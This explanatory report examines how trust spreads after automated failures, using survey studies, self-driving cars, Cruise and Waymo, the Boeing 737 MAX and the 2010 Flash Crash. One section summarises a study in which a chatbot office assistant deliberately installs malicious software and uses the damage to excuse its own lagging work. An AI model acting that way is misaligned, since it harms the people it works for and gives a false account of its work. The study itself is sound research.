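Americans express a similar preference about medicine. For *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults and found them generally open to AI doing administrative and medical tasks, but largely opposed to AI working without human oversight. They were least receptive to AI deciding insurance claims, which is probably the task in the survey most similar to deciding benefits.

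Longoni and colleagues recommend both messages to agencies, but either could mislead. Participants only read a description of the Ohio plan and had no evidence that the official would catch the algorithm's mistakes. An agency could also print a paragraph about how varied government algorithms are even if it had bought the same program that failed in another state.

How people label a failure may also matter. In an extra study, 299 participants read about the same benefits scandal, blamed on an algorithm, a person or a brand. They rated the likelihood of another failure at 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. If that holds outside the laboratory, a headline blaming "the algorithm" will damage trust in other agencies more than one blaming the contractor that supplied it.

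### Whether people still apply

People who lose trust in a benefits system can decide not to apply. Three of the studies asked participants how likely they would be to use a service if they needed it, on a scale from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely), so higher numbers mean more reluctance.

| Service | After an algorithm's failure elsewhere | After a person's failure elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 3.15 | 2.63 |
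| Cash assistance for families with children | 3.97 | 2.93 |
| Consumer complaints | 4.36 | 3.56 |

The respondents were imagining being in need, so fewer people may stay away in practice. Those who do stay away lose money even though nobody miscalculated anything in their case.

Transference may not be the main cause. Expected errors accounted for only about a quarter to a third of the difference in reluctance (0.13 of 0.52 points for disability benefits, 0.31 of 1.04 for family assistance and 0.19 of 0.80 for complaints). Something else must explain the rest, perhaps a dislike of having a program handle one's case at all. There was no comparison group that read no bad news, so we can't tell how much of that dislike was new.

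In one study, participants read that either an algorithm or a person had failed to prevent child abuse in one county, then rated their trust in another state's police. Those who read about the algorithm's failure rated a force that used an algorithm at 2.52 out of 7, while those who read about the person's failure rated a force that used a person instead at 4.02. This difference doesn't establish that distrust spread from one algorithm to the other, because many people might distrust a police algorithm without having heard of any failure.

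### When one AI does harm on purpose

The benefits studies were about calculation errors. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) looked at deliberate harm and did include a comparison group that read about no wrongdoing.

Participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In the harmful version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment and used the damage as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted everyone else's work. In the neutral version, it downloaded ordinary software following the standard procedure. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and others of its kind, were to act immorally, such as by breaking the law after an authority figure told them not to. The table gives the ratings for the wider groups, on a scale from 1 to 7.

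| Group | After the neutral act | After the harmful act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first study) | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants (first study) | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general (second study) | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general (second study) | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the first study, of 720 people, the harm spilled over to both groups of assistants. The increase was larger for the chatbots, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This result fits poorly with the benefits studies, although a real difference might have gone undetected. In the second study, of 684 people, the harm spilled over to AIs in general but not to humans in general.

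Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. Participants in the second study were harsher towards uninvolved AIs than towards uninvolved humans, even though they judged the offending AI itself a little less harshly than the offending human (5.17 against 5.58).

Participants may have had good reason to respond as they did. Everyone has met thousands of people and knows that some are dishonest, so they learn little about people in general from one more dishonest human assistant. The starting score of 4.05 for humans fits this. Most participants had much less experience of AIs, so a single story could reasonably count for more. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people lack stable moral expectations of AIs. If so, the spillover should shrink as people get used to a variety of AI systems, but the researchers didn't test this.

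Between the two studies, the researchers gave the assistant a name (Ezal), widened the groups from assistants to all AIs and all humans, and asked everyone to rate both groups. Any of these changes could have stopped the spillover among humans. The ratings also concern morality, not willingness to depend on a system, so they are only indirect evidence about trust.

### When generalising is reasonable

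Suppose that 10% of benefit systems are faulty, and that one of them has just failed. A second system shares the first one's defect with probability r. If it does, it is certainly faulty. If it doesn't, which has probability 1 − r, it has the same 10% chance of being faulty as any other system. Its overall chance of being faulty is therefore:

r + (1 − r) × 0.10

This simplifies to 0.10 + 0.90r, so each increase of ten percentage points in r raises the chance of a fault by nine percentage points. The values of r below are invented, but they show how wide the range is.

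| What the two systems have in common | r | Chance that the second is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 0 | 10% |
| Similar purpose, different contractors | 0.05 | 14.5% |
| Same contractor, separately written programs | 0.25 | 32.5% |
| Same program, different settings | 0.60 | 64% |
| Exact copy | 1 | 100% |

Longoni and colleagues note that agencies either build their own systems or buy from various suppliers, so the systems are unlikely to be similar. In that case, a reader in Kentucky should become only slightly more worried. The full title of their paper says that people "overgeneralize", but the experiments can't quite establish that. Ratings on a seven-point scale don't measure the probability people had in mind, and participants in most of the studies weren't told what the systems had in common.

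Generalising more from algorithms than from people can be correct. Caseworkers differ, and one caseworker's misreading of a rule mostly stays in one office, whereas a contractor can sell the same program to 20 states. Participants lowered their estimates when they learned that the contractors were different, as they should under the formula. They seem to have started with a high guess for r and revised it when they got better information.

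The formula treats the 10% as known, but in practice nobody knows it. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that 5% or 25% of all systems are faulty, so her estimate for any one system is 15%. An auditor then picks one system at random and finds a fault. That result is five times as likely if the true share is 25% than if it is 5%, so the odds should now be five to one in favour of 25%. Her estimate for every other system rises to about 22%, even if the systems share no code.

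A news story about one faulty system should usually reduce a person's trust in other systems much less than an audit that finds a fault. If 100 independent systems are in use and each has only a 5% chance of being faulty, there is a 99% chance that at least one is faulty, so a report of one fault is almost no evidence about the rest. But if the story exposes a common cause, such as a purchasing rule that let every agency skip testing, it is a good reason to worry even about systems with quite different code.

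### Products built on one AI model

The value of r can be much higher for products built on the same AI model. Many companies pay to use a developer's model and add their own instructions, data and checks, so products with different names, owners and interfaces can share the model that produces their answers.

Suppose a bank's assistant gives customers wrong information about overdraft fees, and an insurer's assistant runs on the same model. Before anyone investigates, there might be a 60% chance that the defect is in the model and not in what the bank added. If so, there might be an 80% chance that it also affects the insurer's product. That chance is below 100% because the insurer may have a check that catches the defect. Multiplying the two gives an r of 0.48, and the insurer's assistant has a 53% chance of being faulty.

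If the bank's engineers trace the error to an out-of-date fee table, r drops to almost zero and the chance that the insurer's system has a fault returns to about 10%. If they trace it to the model instead, r rises to 0.80 and the chance rises to 82%. Publishing the cause would therefore help the insurer's customers a great deal in either case. A general assurance that AI products vary would not help them, and in the second case it would be dangerous.

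People could also generalise too little here. In the study of brands, participants expected another brand to fail less often than another algorithm. Someone who leaves the bank for a competitor may feel safer but get the same model. The shared model can also help, because a developer can fix the defect in every product at once, and trust in all of them could then reasonably recover together. Customers can only adjust their trust this way if they know which model each product uses.

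### Fear of self-driving cars

AAA, the American motoring organisation, has surveyed drivers about self-driving cars since 2016, providing a test outside the laboratory. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) and *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (Insurance Journal, 2018) reported the early results. Later results appear in an AAA release, *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise* (Puma, 2023), and two trade publication articles, *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (CollisionWeek, 2024) and *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (F&I and Showroom, 2025).

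| Survey | Afraid to ride | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | Korosec |
| December 2017 | 63% | Korosec |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | Insurance Journal |
| 2022 | 55% | Puma |
| January 2023 | 68% | Puma |
| 2024 | 66% | CollisionWeek |
| January 2025 | 61% | F&I and Showroom |

The apparent recovery between 2018 and 2022 may not be real. AAA changed its method in 2021 and warns against comparing results from before and after the change. It also worded the reported answers differently. In the early surveys, it reported the share of drivers who would be "too afraid" to ride, while in 2024 it reported 66% as afraid and another 25% as unsure. Someone who was "too afraid" in 2018 might have chosen "unsure" in 2024.

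In AAA's surveys, fear of self-driving vehicles fell by 15 percentage points during 2017. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and by that spring fear had risen by 10 points in about four months. AAA asked about self-driving vehicles in general, so a crash involving one company's car seems to have reduced trust in self-driving vehicles generally. But other incidents occurred in those months, and the surveys had no comparison group.

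A year later, Insurance Journal (2019) reported that only 19% of survey respondents would be comfortable putting family members in a fully self-driving car, although 55% thought most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029.

The 13-point jump in 2023 surprised AAA. Its director of automotive research, Greg Brannon, linked it to crashes in which drivers had relied too heavily on existing technology. These crashes involved driver assistance, which steers or brakes while a person remains responsible for the car. Some distrust could plausibly have spread from assisted to driverless cars, because the two are easy to confuse. In the same survey, 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision, and nearly one in ten believed they could buy a car that would drive while they slept.

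Other survey data count against this explanation. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026) reports that trust in driver assistance and comfort with fully automated trains and subways both rose over the period, while comfort with robotaxis and privately owned driverless cars fell. If crashes with driver assistance had been spreading distrust, one would expect trust in driver assistance to fall first. The sample included only licensed drivers who had some familiarity with vehicle automation, so they were better able than most people to tell the technologies apart.

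People came to trust one kind of automation more and another kind less, so these trends don't look like blanket rejection. However, "malfunction" was the most common worry about every kind.

### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise and Waymo were both running driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023, so events there show whether one company's failure reduced trust in its closest competitor.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the robotaxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

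Cruise's first public account left out the dragging. The California Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had initially shown it footage that ended when the car first stopped, and that the department had learned of the later movement from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later reported that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging themselves.

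On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November. A year later, the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. It cited the time and money needed to expand, as well as growing competition, so the crash was not the only reason for the closure.

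Some of that competition came from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The department suspended only Cruise's permits, and Waymo's cars stayed on the road. In March 2024, another state regulator allowed Waymo to expand its paid service to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula. Waymo reported more than 50,000 paid rides a week that May and more than 250,000 by April 2025. Gizmodo reported that Waymo was offering rides in 11 cities by spring 2026.

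Regulators had good reasons to treat Waymo and Cruise differently. Waymo had developed its own driving software, so it probably didn't share most of Cruise's defects, and Cruise's managers were responsible for the company's false report. Some questions about Cruise's cars also applied to Waymo's. Getting out of traffic after a collision is sensible, and another company's engineers might have programmed a car to do it without checking for a person underneath. Regulators could ask Waymo about this without taking its cars off the road.

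National opinion barely changed after the crash. AAA's first survey afterward found 66% of drivers afraid, two points fewer than the year before, which is well within the margin of error. Some people may still have held the crash against other companies. Most drivers were already afraid, and the survey didn't measure whether their fear had grown. The fall to 61% in 2025 is also within the margin of error, which is about six points for a change between two surveys because each had a margin of roughly four.

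Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025) adds that the share of drivers who would trust a self-driving vehicle rose from 9% to 13% that year, while 53% said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. More recent surveys also find little enthusiasm, though they word the question differently, so their results can't be added to AAA's series. In February 2026, 71% of 5,119 adults said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and 23% said they would be at least somewhat comfortable (Bishop, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, 2026). In a University of Texas at Austin survey of 8,567 adults, 25% were comfortable with the idea. Broderick's *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (October 2026) suggests that attitudes may be becoming more favorable.

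Waymo could grow despite these numbers because a taxi company needs only a small minority of people to be willing customers. Even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, just 5% of 1,280 residents surveyed had recently used a driverless ride service, and most remained sceptical about its safety, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). In a YouGov poll, 78% of Americans said they would choose a taxi with a human driver if price and convenience were the same.

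Bishop found that 40% of people who have tried a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Direct experience may well have reassured some of them, as the running-score model predicts. But nervous people are also less likely to book a ride, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate the two explanations.

Ride numbers also leave out people who share the streets with the cars. In the University of Texas at Austin survey, only 22% felt comfortable walking or cycling near an autonomous vehicle. Pedestrians can't avoid the cars by booking a different taxi, as passengers can, so they depend on the regulator to take unsafe ones off the road. To do so, the regulator needs an honest account of each crash.

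## Grounding, redesign and re-approval: the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft regulators also depend on honest accounts from manufacturers. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, Democratic investigators in the House of Representatives concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the 737 MAX from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan. The aircraft resumed passenger flights a few months later, and its first American flights were nearly full, although many people had told pollsters they would avoid it.

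### How MCAS acted on a faulty sensor

MCAS exists because of the MAX's engines. They are larger than those on the previous model, the 737 NG, so Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. The FAA's (2020) review summary explains that this made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in a few unusual situations, such as when the aircraft is close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Boeing therefore added MCAS, software that pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS operated only when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up.

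Two vanes, one on each side of the nose, measure the angle of attack, which is the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. The original MCAS acted on the reading from just one of them. If that vane got stuck on a high reading, this is what happened:

1. MCAS tilted the stabilizer and pushed the nose down.
2. A pilot pressed the electric trim switch to tilt the stabilizer back.
3. When the pilot released the switch, MCAS reset.
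4. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Each MCAS command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, however far it had already moved. If MCAS moved it three units each time and the pilot moved it back two, it would be five units out of place after five rounds. After enough of these commands, pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the control column.

The same bad reading could also corrupt the airspeed and altitude displays, and it set off the stick shaker, which loudly vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, according to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026). An alert that the two vanes disagreed would have helped. Boeing had intended this alert to be standard, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge.

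House investigators found that Boeing had concealed MCAS's existence from pilots. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement vane that a repairer had miscalibrated. It crashed 13 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board. In an emergency order the following week, the FAA told crews to use a revised procedure if the stabilizer moved by itself. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) gives both flight times.

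Flight data from both accidents showed that the crews could not manage the moving stabilizer and the various alarms together. In principle, pilots could stop MCAS with an existing procedure, but they had to recognise a fault that looked like several different faults, remember the procedure and carry it out within minutes of take-off.

### Grounding and redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX only after satellite tracking data and wreckage from the second crash suggested a link with the first. Dozens of other countries also grounded the aircraft, and the groundings disrupted 8,600 flights a week at 59 airlines, according to Zhang's (2020) MIT master's thesis, *A Statistical Analysis of the Potential Impact of Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*.

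During the 20 months that followed, Boeing changed how MCAS worked and the FAA tested the changes.

| Original design | Redesign | Effect for pilots |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS used one vane | MCAS ignores the vanes if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | One bad vane should no longer push the nose down |
| MCAS could activate again and again | It activates once, and can't do so again until the angle of attack has returned to a low value | Their corrections last |
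| Repeated commands could add up without a safe limit | MCAS stops while the control column can still raise the nose | They can keep control with the column alone |
| The disagreement alert depended on an optional gauge | The alert works on every MAX | They can see that a vane may be faulty |

The changes to repeated activation and total movement let pilots overcome MCAS by ordinary flying, even if it activates by mistake. Comparing the vanes protects the aircraft before pilots have to do anything, but it can't identify which reading is wrong when the two conflict. Although MCAS can stay off in that case, since the aircraft rarely needs it, the pilots still have to work out which instruments to believe.

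Boeing added or revised eight procedures in the flight manual, and the FAA required every US airline pilot to complete special training before flying the MAX. The training included practising responses to MCAS failures in a flight simulator, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The FAA also required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system. This requirement matters as much as any single software change, because the original design gave pilots a task that the crews in both crashes had been unable to complete in time, and better training alone would not have removed that task.

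The review found problems beyond the ones that caused the crashes. Boeing first focused on when MCAS activated and reset, but the FAA widened the review to the whole system that adjusts the stabilizer automatically. Boeing and the FAA then found a very unlikely computer fault that would also have required a quick response from pilots. Boeing added a monitor that compares the two flight-control computers and shuts down erroneous commands. Boeing also separated wires that were too close together to meet the rules.

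### Changes to certification

Boeing had helped to certify its own aircraft. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA lets approved companies carry out some certification work on its behalf. Boeing's unit is formally independent within the company and represents the FAA, but its members work for Boeing. House investigators identified "conflicted representation" as one of the main problems and also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020).

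The FAA itself decided whether each change in the redesign met the rules. Its staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. A technical board also checked Boeing's fixes. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022), the board's members came from NASA, the US Air Force and other government bodies, and none had worked on the original certification. Regulators from Canada, Brazil and the European Union joined the FAA in assessing the new training with airline crews. Foreign regulators received the same data from Boeing and made their own decisions about the aircraft's return.

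These checks made the approval of one redesign more independent. In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, Congress added requirements for later aircraft, covering safety assessments and studies of how pilots respond to a design. The MAX 10, the largest version, was the first commercial aircraft to meet all of the act's requirements, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026).

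Boeing's enhanced angle-of-attack system is designed to identify which vane is wrong. The software compares the two vanes and also checks each against how it should behave at that stage of flight. At take-off, for example, a working vane briefly swings to a high value and then settles near zero as the aircraft gains speed. If a vane behaves differently, the software blocks its data and shows the pilots which side has failed. Boeing applied the new checks to the vane failures it found in several million flight records, and reported that they would have caught every one. That is encouraging, but a test on past failures can't show how the system would handle a new kind.

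The MAX 10 also has a switch to silence the stick shaker. Canada's regulator demanded it when the MAX returned to service, because the noise and shaking make it harder for pilots to fly safely.

Older aircraft will get these improvements slowly. In December 2022, Congress exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10 from its deadline for stricter cockpit-alert standards in return for later changes to the whole fleet, according to *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*, a report in Air Freight News. The plan in the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) tied the deadlines for those changes to the date of the MAX 10's approval. The FAA approved the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, so newly built MAX aircraft must have the improvements from October 2027, and those already in service must have them by October 2029, 11 years after the Lion Air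 crash.

### What passengers said and did

Polls before the 737 MAX returned to service suggested that it would fly with many empty seats. The Los Angeles Times' *Many fliers say they will avoid Boeing’s 737 Max* and AVweb's *Flying Public Has Mixed View Of The 737 MAX* reported early surveys. INFORMS's *When Boeing’s 737 MAX Returns to the Skies* (2020), by the MIT professor Arnold Barnett, covered a later one, and the travel news site Skift reported a poll published the day before American Airlines resumed MAX flights.

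| Pollster | Date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere Research | April–May 2019 | 14% of US passengers would definitely fly on the MAX within six months of its return; at least 20% would definitely avoid it | Los Angeles Times |
| Barclays | May 2019 | 44% would wait at least a year | AVweb |
| UBS | 2019 | 70% would hesitate to book; 8% would never fly on it | AVweb |
| Bank of America | December 2019 | 20% of those who had heard of the controversy would readily board | INFORMS |
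| Reuters/Ipsos | December 2020 | After hearing about the aircraft's safety issues, 57% were unlikely to fly on it | Skift |

The survey questions differ too much to show a trend. In the Atmosphere survey, nearly two-thirds of respondents weren't sure whether they would want to fly on the MAX even a year after its return.

UBS expected far fewer passengers, about 3%, to avoid the MAX in practice. Its other figures suggest how it may have reached that estimate. Of the 70% who were hesitant, 12% said continued safe operation wouldn't reassure them, or about 8% of all respondents. Two-thirds of respondents rarely checked the aircraft type. If the same was true of that 8%, only about 3% of passengers would both refuse to fly on a MAX and notice it when booking. UBS had to rely on survey answers because the MAX was grounded and there were no actual bookings to count.

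American Airlines resumed MAX flights on 29 December 2020, between Miami and New York's LaGuardia airport. It told passengers in advance that they would be on a MAX and let them switch to another aircraft for free. Skift reported that 13 of the first week's 14 flights were more than 90% full, compared with an average of 65% across the airline in the first nine months of 2020. A spokesperson said the airline's data didn't suggest that customers were avoiding the aircraft.

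The occupancy figures reflect what passengers did after being warned, so they are stronger evidence than a poll. But they come from New Year's week, one of the busiest since the pandemic began, and officials and aviation enthusiasts took many of the seats on the first day. Henry Harteveldt, who runs Atmosphere Research, pointed out that few people change plans over the type of aircraft once they reach the airport. They are more likely to avoid it when booking, and occupancy figures don't show who booked something else.

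Zhang's thesis looked at bookings, but the data came from before the MAX returned to service. On 1 March 2020, Zhang counted occupied seats on American's online seat maps for 12 daily flights from Miami to LaGuardia in August. American planned to use the MAX for five of them from 18 August. If travellers were avoiding the MAX, those five flights should have had fewer occupied seats from that date than before it.

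They had 28.96 on average, compared with 29.6 before, a difference that could easily be chance. The five flights' share of the day's bookings fell from 51.4% to 50.1%, which could also be chance. After adjusting for fares, departure times and days of the week, Zhang estimated that a MAX flight had 1.7 fewer occupied seats. The p-value was 0.08, so a gap at least this large would appear about 8% of the time if the aircraft type made no difference. On an Air Canada route from Calgary to Toronto, the scheduled MAX flights had slightly more occupied seats than the earlier flights. But Zhang collected those data in mid-April, when the pandemic had left many flights with no bookings.

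Zhang concluded that these customers showed no clear avoidance. That conclusion is reasonable, but a small study can miss an effect. The estimate and its p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from about 3.6 fewer seats per flight to 0.2 more. The flights had about 29 occupied seats each, so the results are compatible with anything from no avoidance to the loss of one early booking in eight. If the true loss had been 3%, as UBS predicted, the study would have had only about a 15% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold.

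The data count against the more alarming polls. If 20% of the passengers had avoided the MAX, each flight would have lost about six of these bookings, and Zhang would almost certainly have noticed. But the result applies only to people who booked months ahead on two routes and chose a seat. They were also booking an aircraft that regulators had not yet cleared, for a date that American later postponed.

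### Why passengers came back

One possible explanation is that Boeing really had repaired the aircraft, though this explains the behaviour of pilots better than that of passengers. American Airlines pilots had pledged not to fly the MAX until they were confident in it, according to INFORMS, and their union said none of them filed a negative report in the first week. Passengers had no comparable way to judge the repair, and they had boarded the MAX for more than four months after the Lion Air crash, while it still had the fault.

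Passengers could instead have trusted the people who checked the aircraft. Barnett predicted that they would, because leading aviation experts around the world were examining the MAX and had a very good safety record. Steve Dickson, the FAA administrator who had flown the aircraft during the review, said he was "100% comfortable" with his family flying on it, FlightGlobal reported. But in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, nearly six weeks after the FAA's approval, most respondents still said they were unlikely to fly on the MAX. Official approval may have reassured some passengers, but evidently not most people who were thinking about the crashes.

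Price and convenience seem more important. In that poll, 41% said that price mattered most when buying a ticket, and only 3% said the aircraft model did. A passenger who dislikes the MAX might still take it because the next flight leaves four hours later. Lower fares could also hide avoidance. Barnett explained that airlines' pricing software automatically cuts fares on flights that sell badly, so a MAX could be full because bargain hunters had replaced nervous travellers. Zhang found little difference in fares between the Tuesday when the MAX flights were due to start and the Tuesday before, so discounts probably don't explain the results on that route, but American's first-week figures don't include fares.

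Many passengers also didn't know which aircraft they were flying on. By December 2020, only 39% of US adults were familiar with the two crashes, down from about half in May 2019. Of that 39%, 73% could name Boeing as the manufacturer, or fewer than three in ten adults overall. The pollsters told all respondents about the safety issues, so respondents were better informed than the public buying tickets. It could also be hard to find out which flights used a MAX. Zhang noted that Southwest, the largest MAX operator, didn't show this on its website, and some travel agencies showed it only after an extra click.

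American had told its first-week passengers that they would be flying on a MAX, so ignorance can't explain why they boarded. Surveys disagree about how many travellers check the aircraft type. Atmosphere found that two-thirds of business travellers and about half of leisure travellers do, though mostly to find out about comfort and amenities.

Time may have helped too. After a DC-10 crashed in Iowa in 1989, bookings on DC-10s dropped substantially, but travelers stopped avoiding the aircraft within six months. The MAX was grounded for 20 months, so many people who would have avoided it in April 2019 may have stopped thinking about it before it flew again.

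The evidence suggests that price, convenience and passengers not knowing which aircraft they were booked on explain most of the gap between the polls and the bookings. Regulators would not have let the MAX fly without the repair and the outside reviews. But passengers probably would have returned after a much weaker repair if regulators had approved it, so the pressure to fix the aircraft properly had to come from something other than ticket sales.

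Some people still say they distrust the aircraft. Guan's *Negative Thoughts Among Passengers Caused by Accidents of Boeing 737 Series Aircraft* reports a 2025 online survey of 500 people, in which 14% said they deliberately avoided the Boeing 737 series. The respondents weren't a random sample and the question covered every 737, so the figure is weak evidence about the MAX or actual bookings.

### Trust in Boeing and the FAA

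Trust in Boeing was a separate problem from trust in the aircraft. After the grounding, respondents to the Atmosphere survey were ten times more likely than before to call the company irresponsible, arrogant and unsafe. If the House investigators were right about concealment, Boeing had failed in integrity as well as competence, and new software could repair only the failure of competence.

The FAA responded in 2019 by stopping Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of problems with production quality. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate, and is the last step before delivery. Design approval is a separate decision that covers every aircraft of that type.

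In January 2024, a panel known as a door plug flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-air. The accident raised new doubts about Boeing's factories, though MCAS wasn't involved. The FAA limited production of the MAX to 38 aircraft a month. Its own inspectors had taken over the final check from Boeing and had been issuing the MAX's airworthiness certificates for more than four years, but this had not been enough to prevent a dangerous manufacturing fault.

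Boeing regained its authority in stages. In May 2025, the FAA renewed the company's general authorization for three years. From 29 September, it let Boeing certify some MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weekly with government inspectors. The FAA (2025) said this would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and check that employees could report safety problems without fear of retribution.

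On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for all its MAX and 787 aircraft. Eight months of data had shown comparable findings in the weeks when Boeing issued the certificates and the weeks when the government did. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that by that summer the FAA had also raised the production limit to 47 aircraft a month.

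Having Boeing and the FAA inspect in alternating weeks was a sensible test. The same factories were building the same aircraft, so a consistent difference in findings would have suggested that Boeing was more lenient. However, Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing their work, and may have been more careful than they will be in later years. Both groups could also have missed the same defects, such as faults hidden inside finished aircraft. The FAA's announcement included no defect counts, so outsiders could not use it to judge how close the results were.

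Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) described the decision as a sign that Boeing was regaining its regulators' trust, but Airways, an aviation magazine, noted that it covers individual aircraft and doesn't let Boeing approve the designs again. When the FAA (2026) certified the smaller MAX 7 that August, it said that its own staff had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilot alerts. The FAA treated Boeing's ability to inspect a finished aircraft separately from its judgement about a new design, as calibrated trust requires.

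The FAA's oversight came under review again in November 2026. The Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA supervises aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, citing the door-plug accident and recent reports of shortcomings, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). The FAA has justified returning the certificates to Boeing partly by saying that its inspectors can now look for defects earlier in production, and the audit could show whether they are catching them.

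## Automatic trading limits after the 2010 Flash Crash

During the Flash Crash on 6 May 2010, the main US market in stock-index futures stopped for five seconds. Prices began to recover soon after it reopened, long before anyone knew what had gone wrong. Regulators and exchanges then put automatic limits around automated trading, and they have been adjusting those limits ever since. They never took automated trading out of service, whereas the FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months while Boeing fixed it.

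### How the crash unfolded

Investors were already nervous that day because of the debt crisis in Europe. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*. The 75,000 contracts that Chilton identified as the trigger were E-minis, futures whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. A mutual fund group began selling them at 2:32 pm to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held.

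The fund's program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 30,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next would be 2,700. This rule is sensible when heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. In a volatile market, heavy trading may not mean that, so the program could sell faster just as buyers were running out.

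High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts at first. Arbitrageurs did too, buying cheap E-minis and selling the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28, the remaining orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

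At that point an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. An auction then set a new starting price. The E-mini rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes, according to Duffy's (2010) Senate testimony for the exchange.

Many individual shares kept falling. Stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a price drops to a certain level, triggered a wave of sales when there were few buyers. Some sales went through at "stub quotes", placeholder offers of as little as a cent that market makers post to meet their duty to quote a price. Procter & Gamble fell from over $60 to $39.37 in about three and a half minutes, then was back above $60 a minute later (Boulton, Braga-Alves and Kulchania, *The Flash Crash*, 2014). By 3:08 most prices had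 returned to normal.

### Disputes over the cause

CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, disputed the importance of the big sell order. The order was only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 5% of sales during the steepest part of the fall, and more than half of it was executed while prices were rising. The regulators' figures fit that last point, since the fund still had about 40,000 contracts to sell at 2:45. Waddell & Reed, a fund manager that had traded E-minis that afternoon, also said the market normally absorbed trades the size of its own easily (reported by the trade publication FOW in *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*).

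However, an order's share of trading volume can understate its effect, because fast traders may resell the same contract many times, adding to the volume without bringing in anyone who wants to keep it. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who normally act as go-betweens never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, so they could absorb only a small part of an order for 75,000. This makes the order a plausible trigger, though it might have done little harm on a calmer day.

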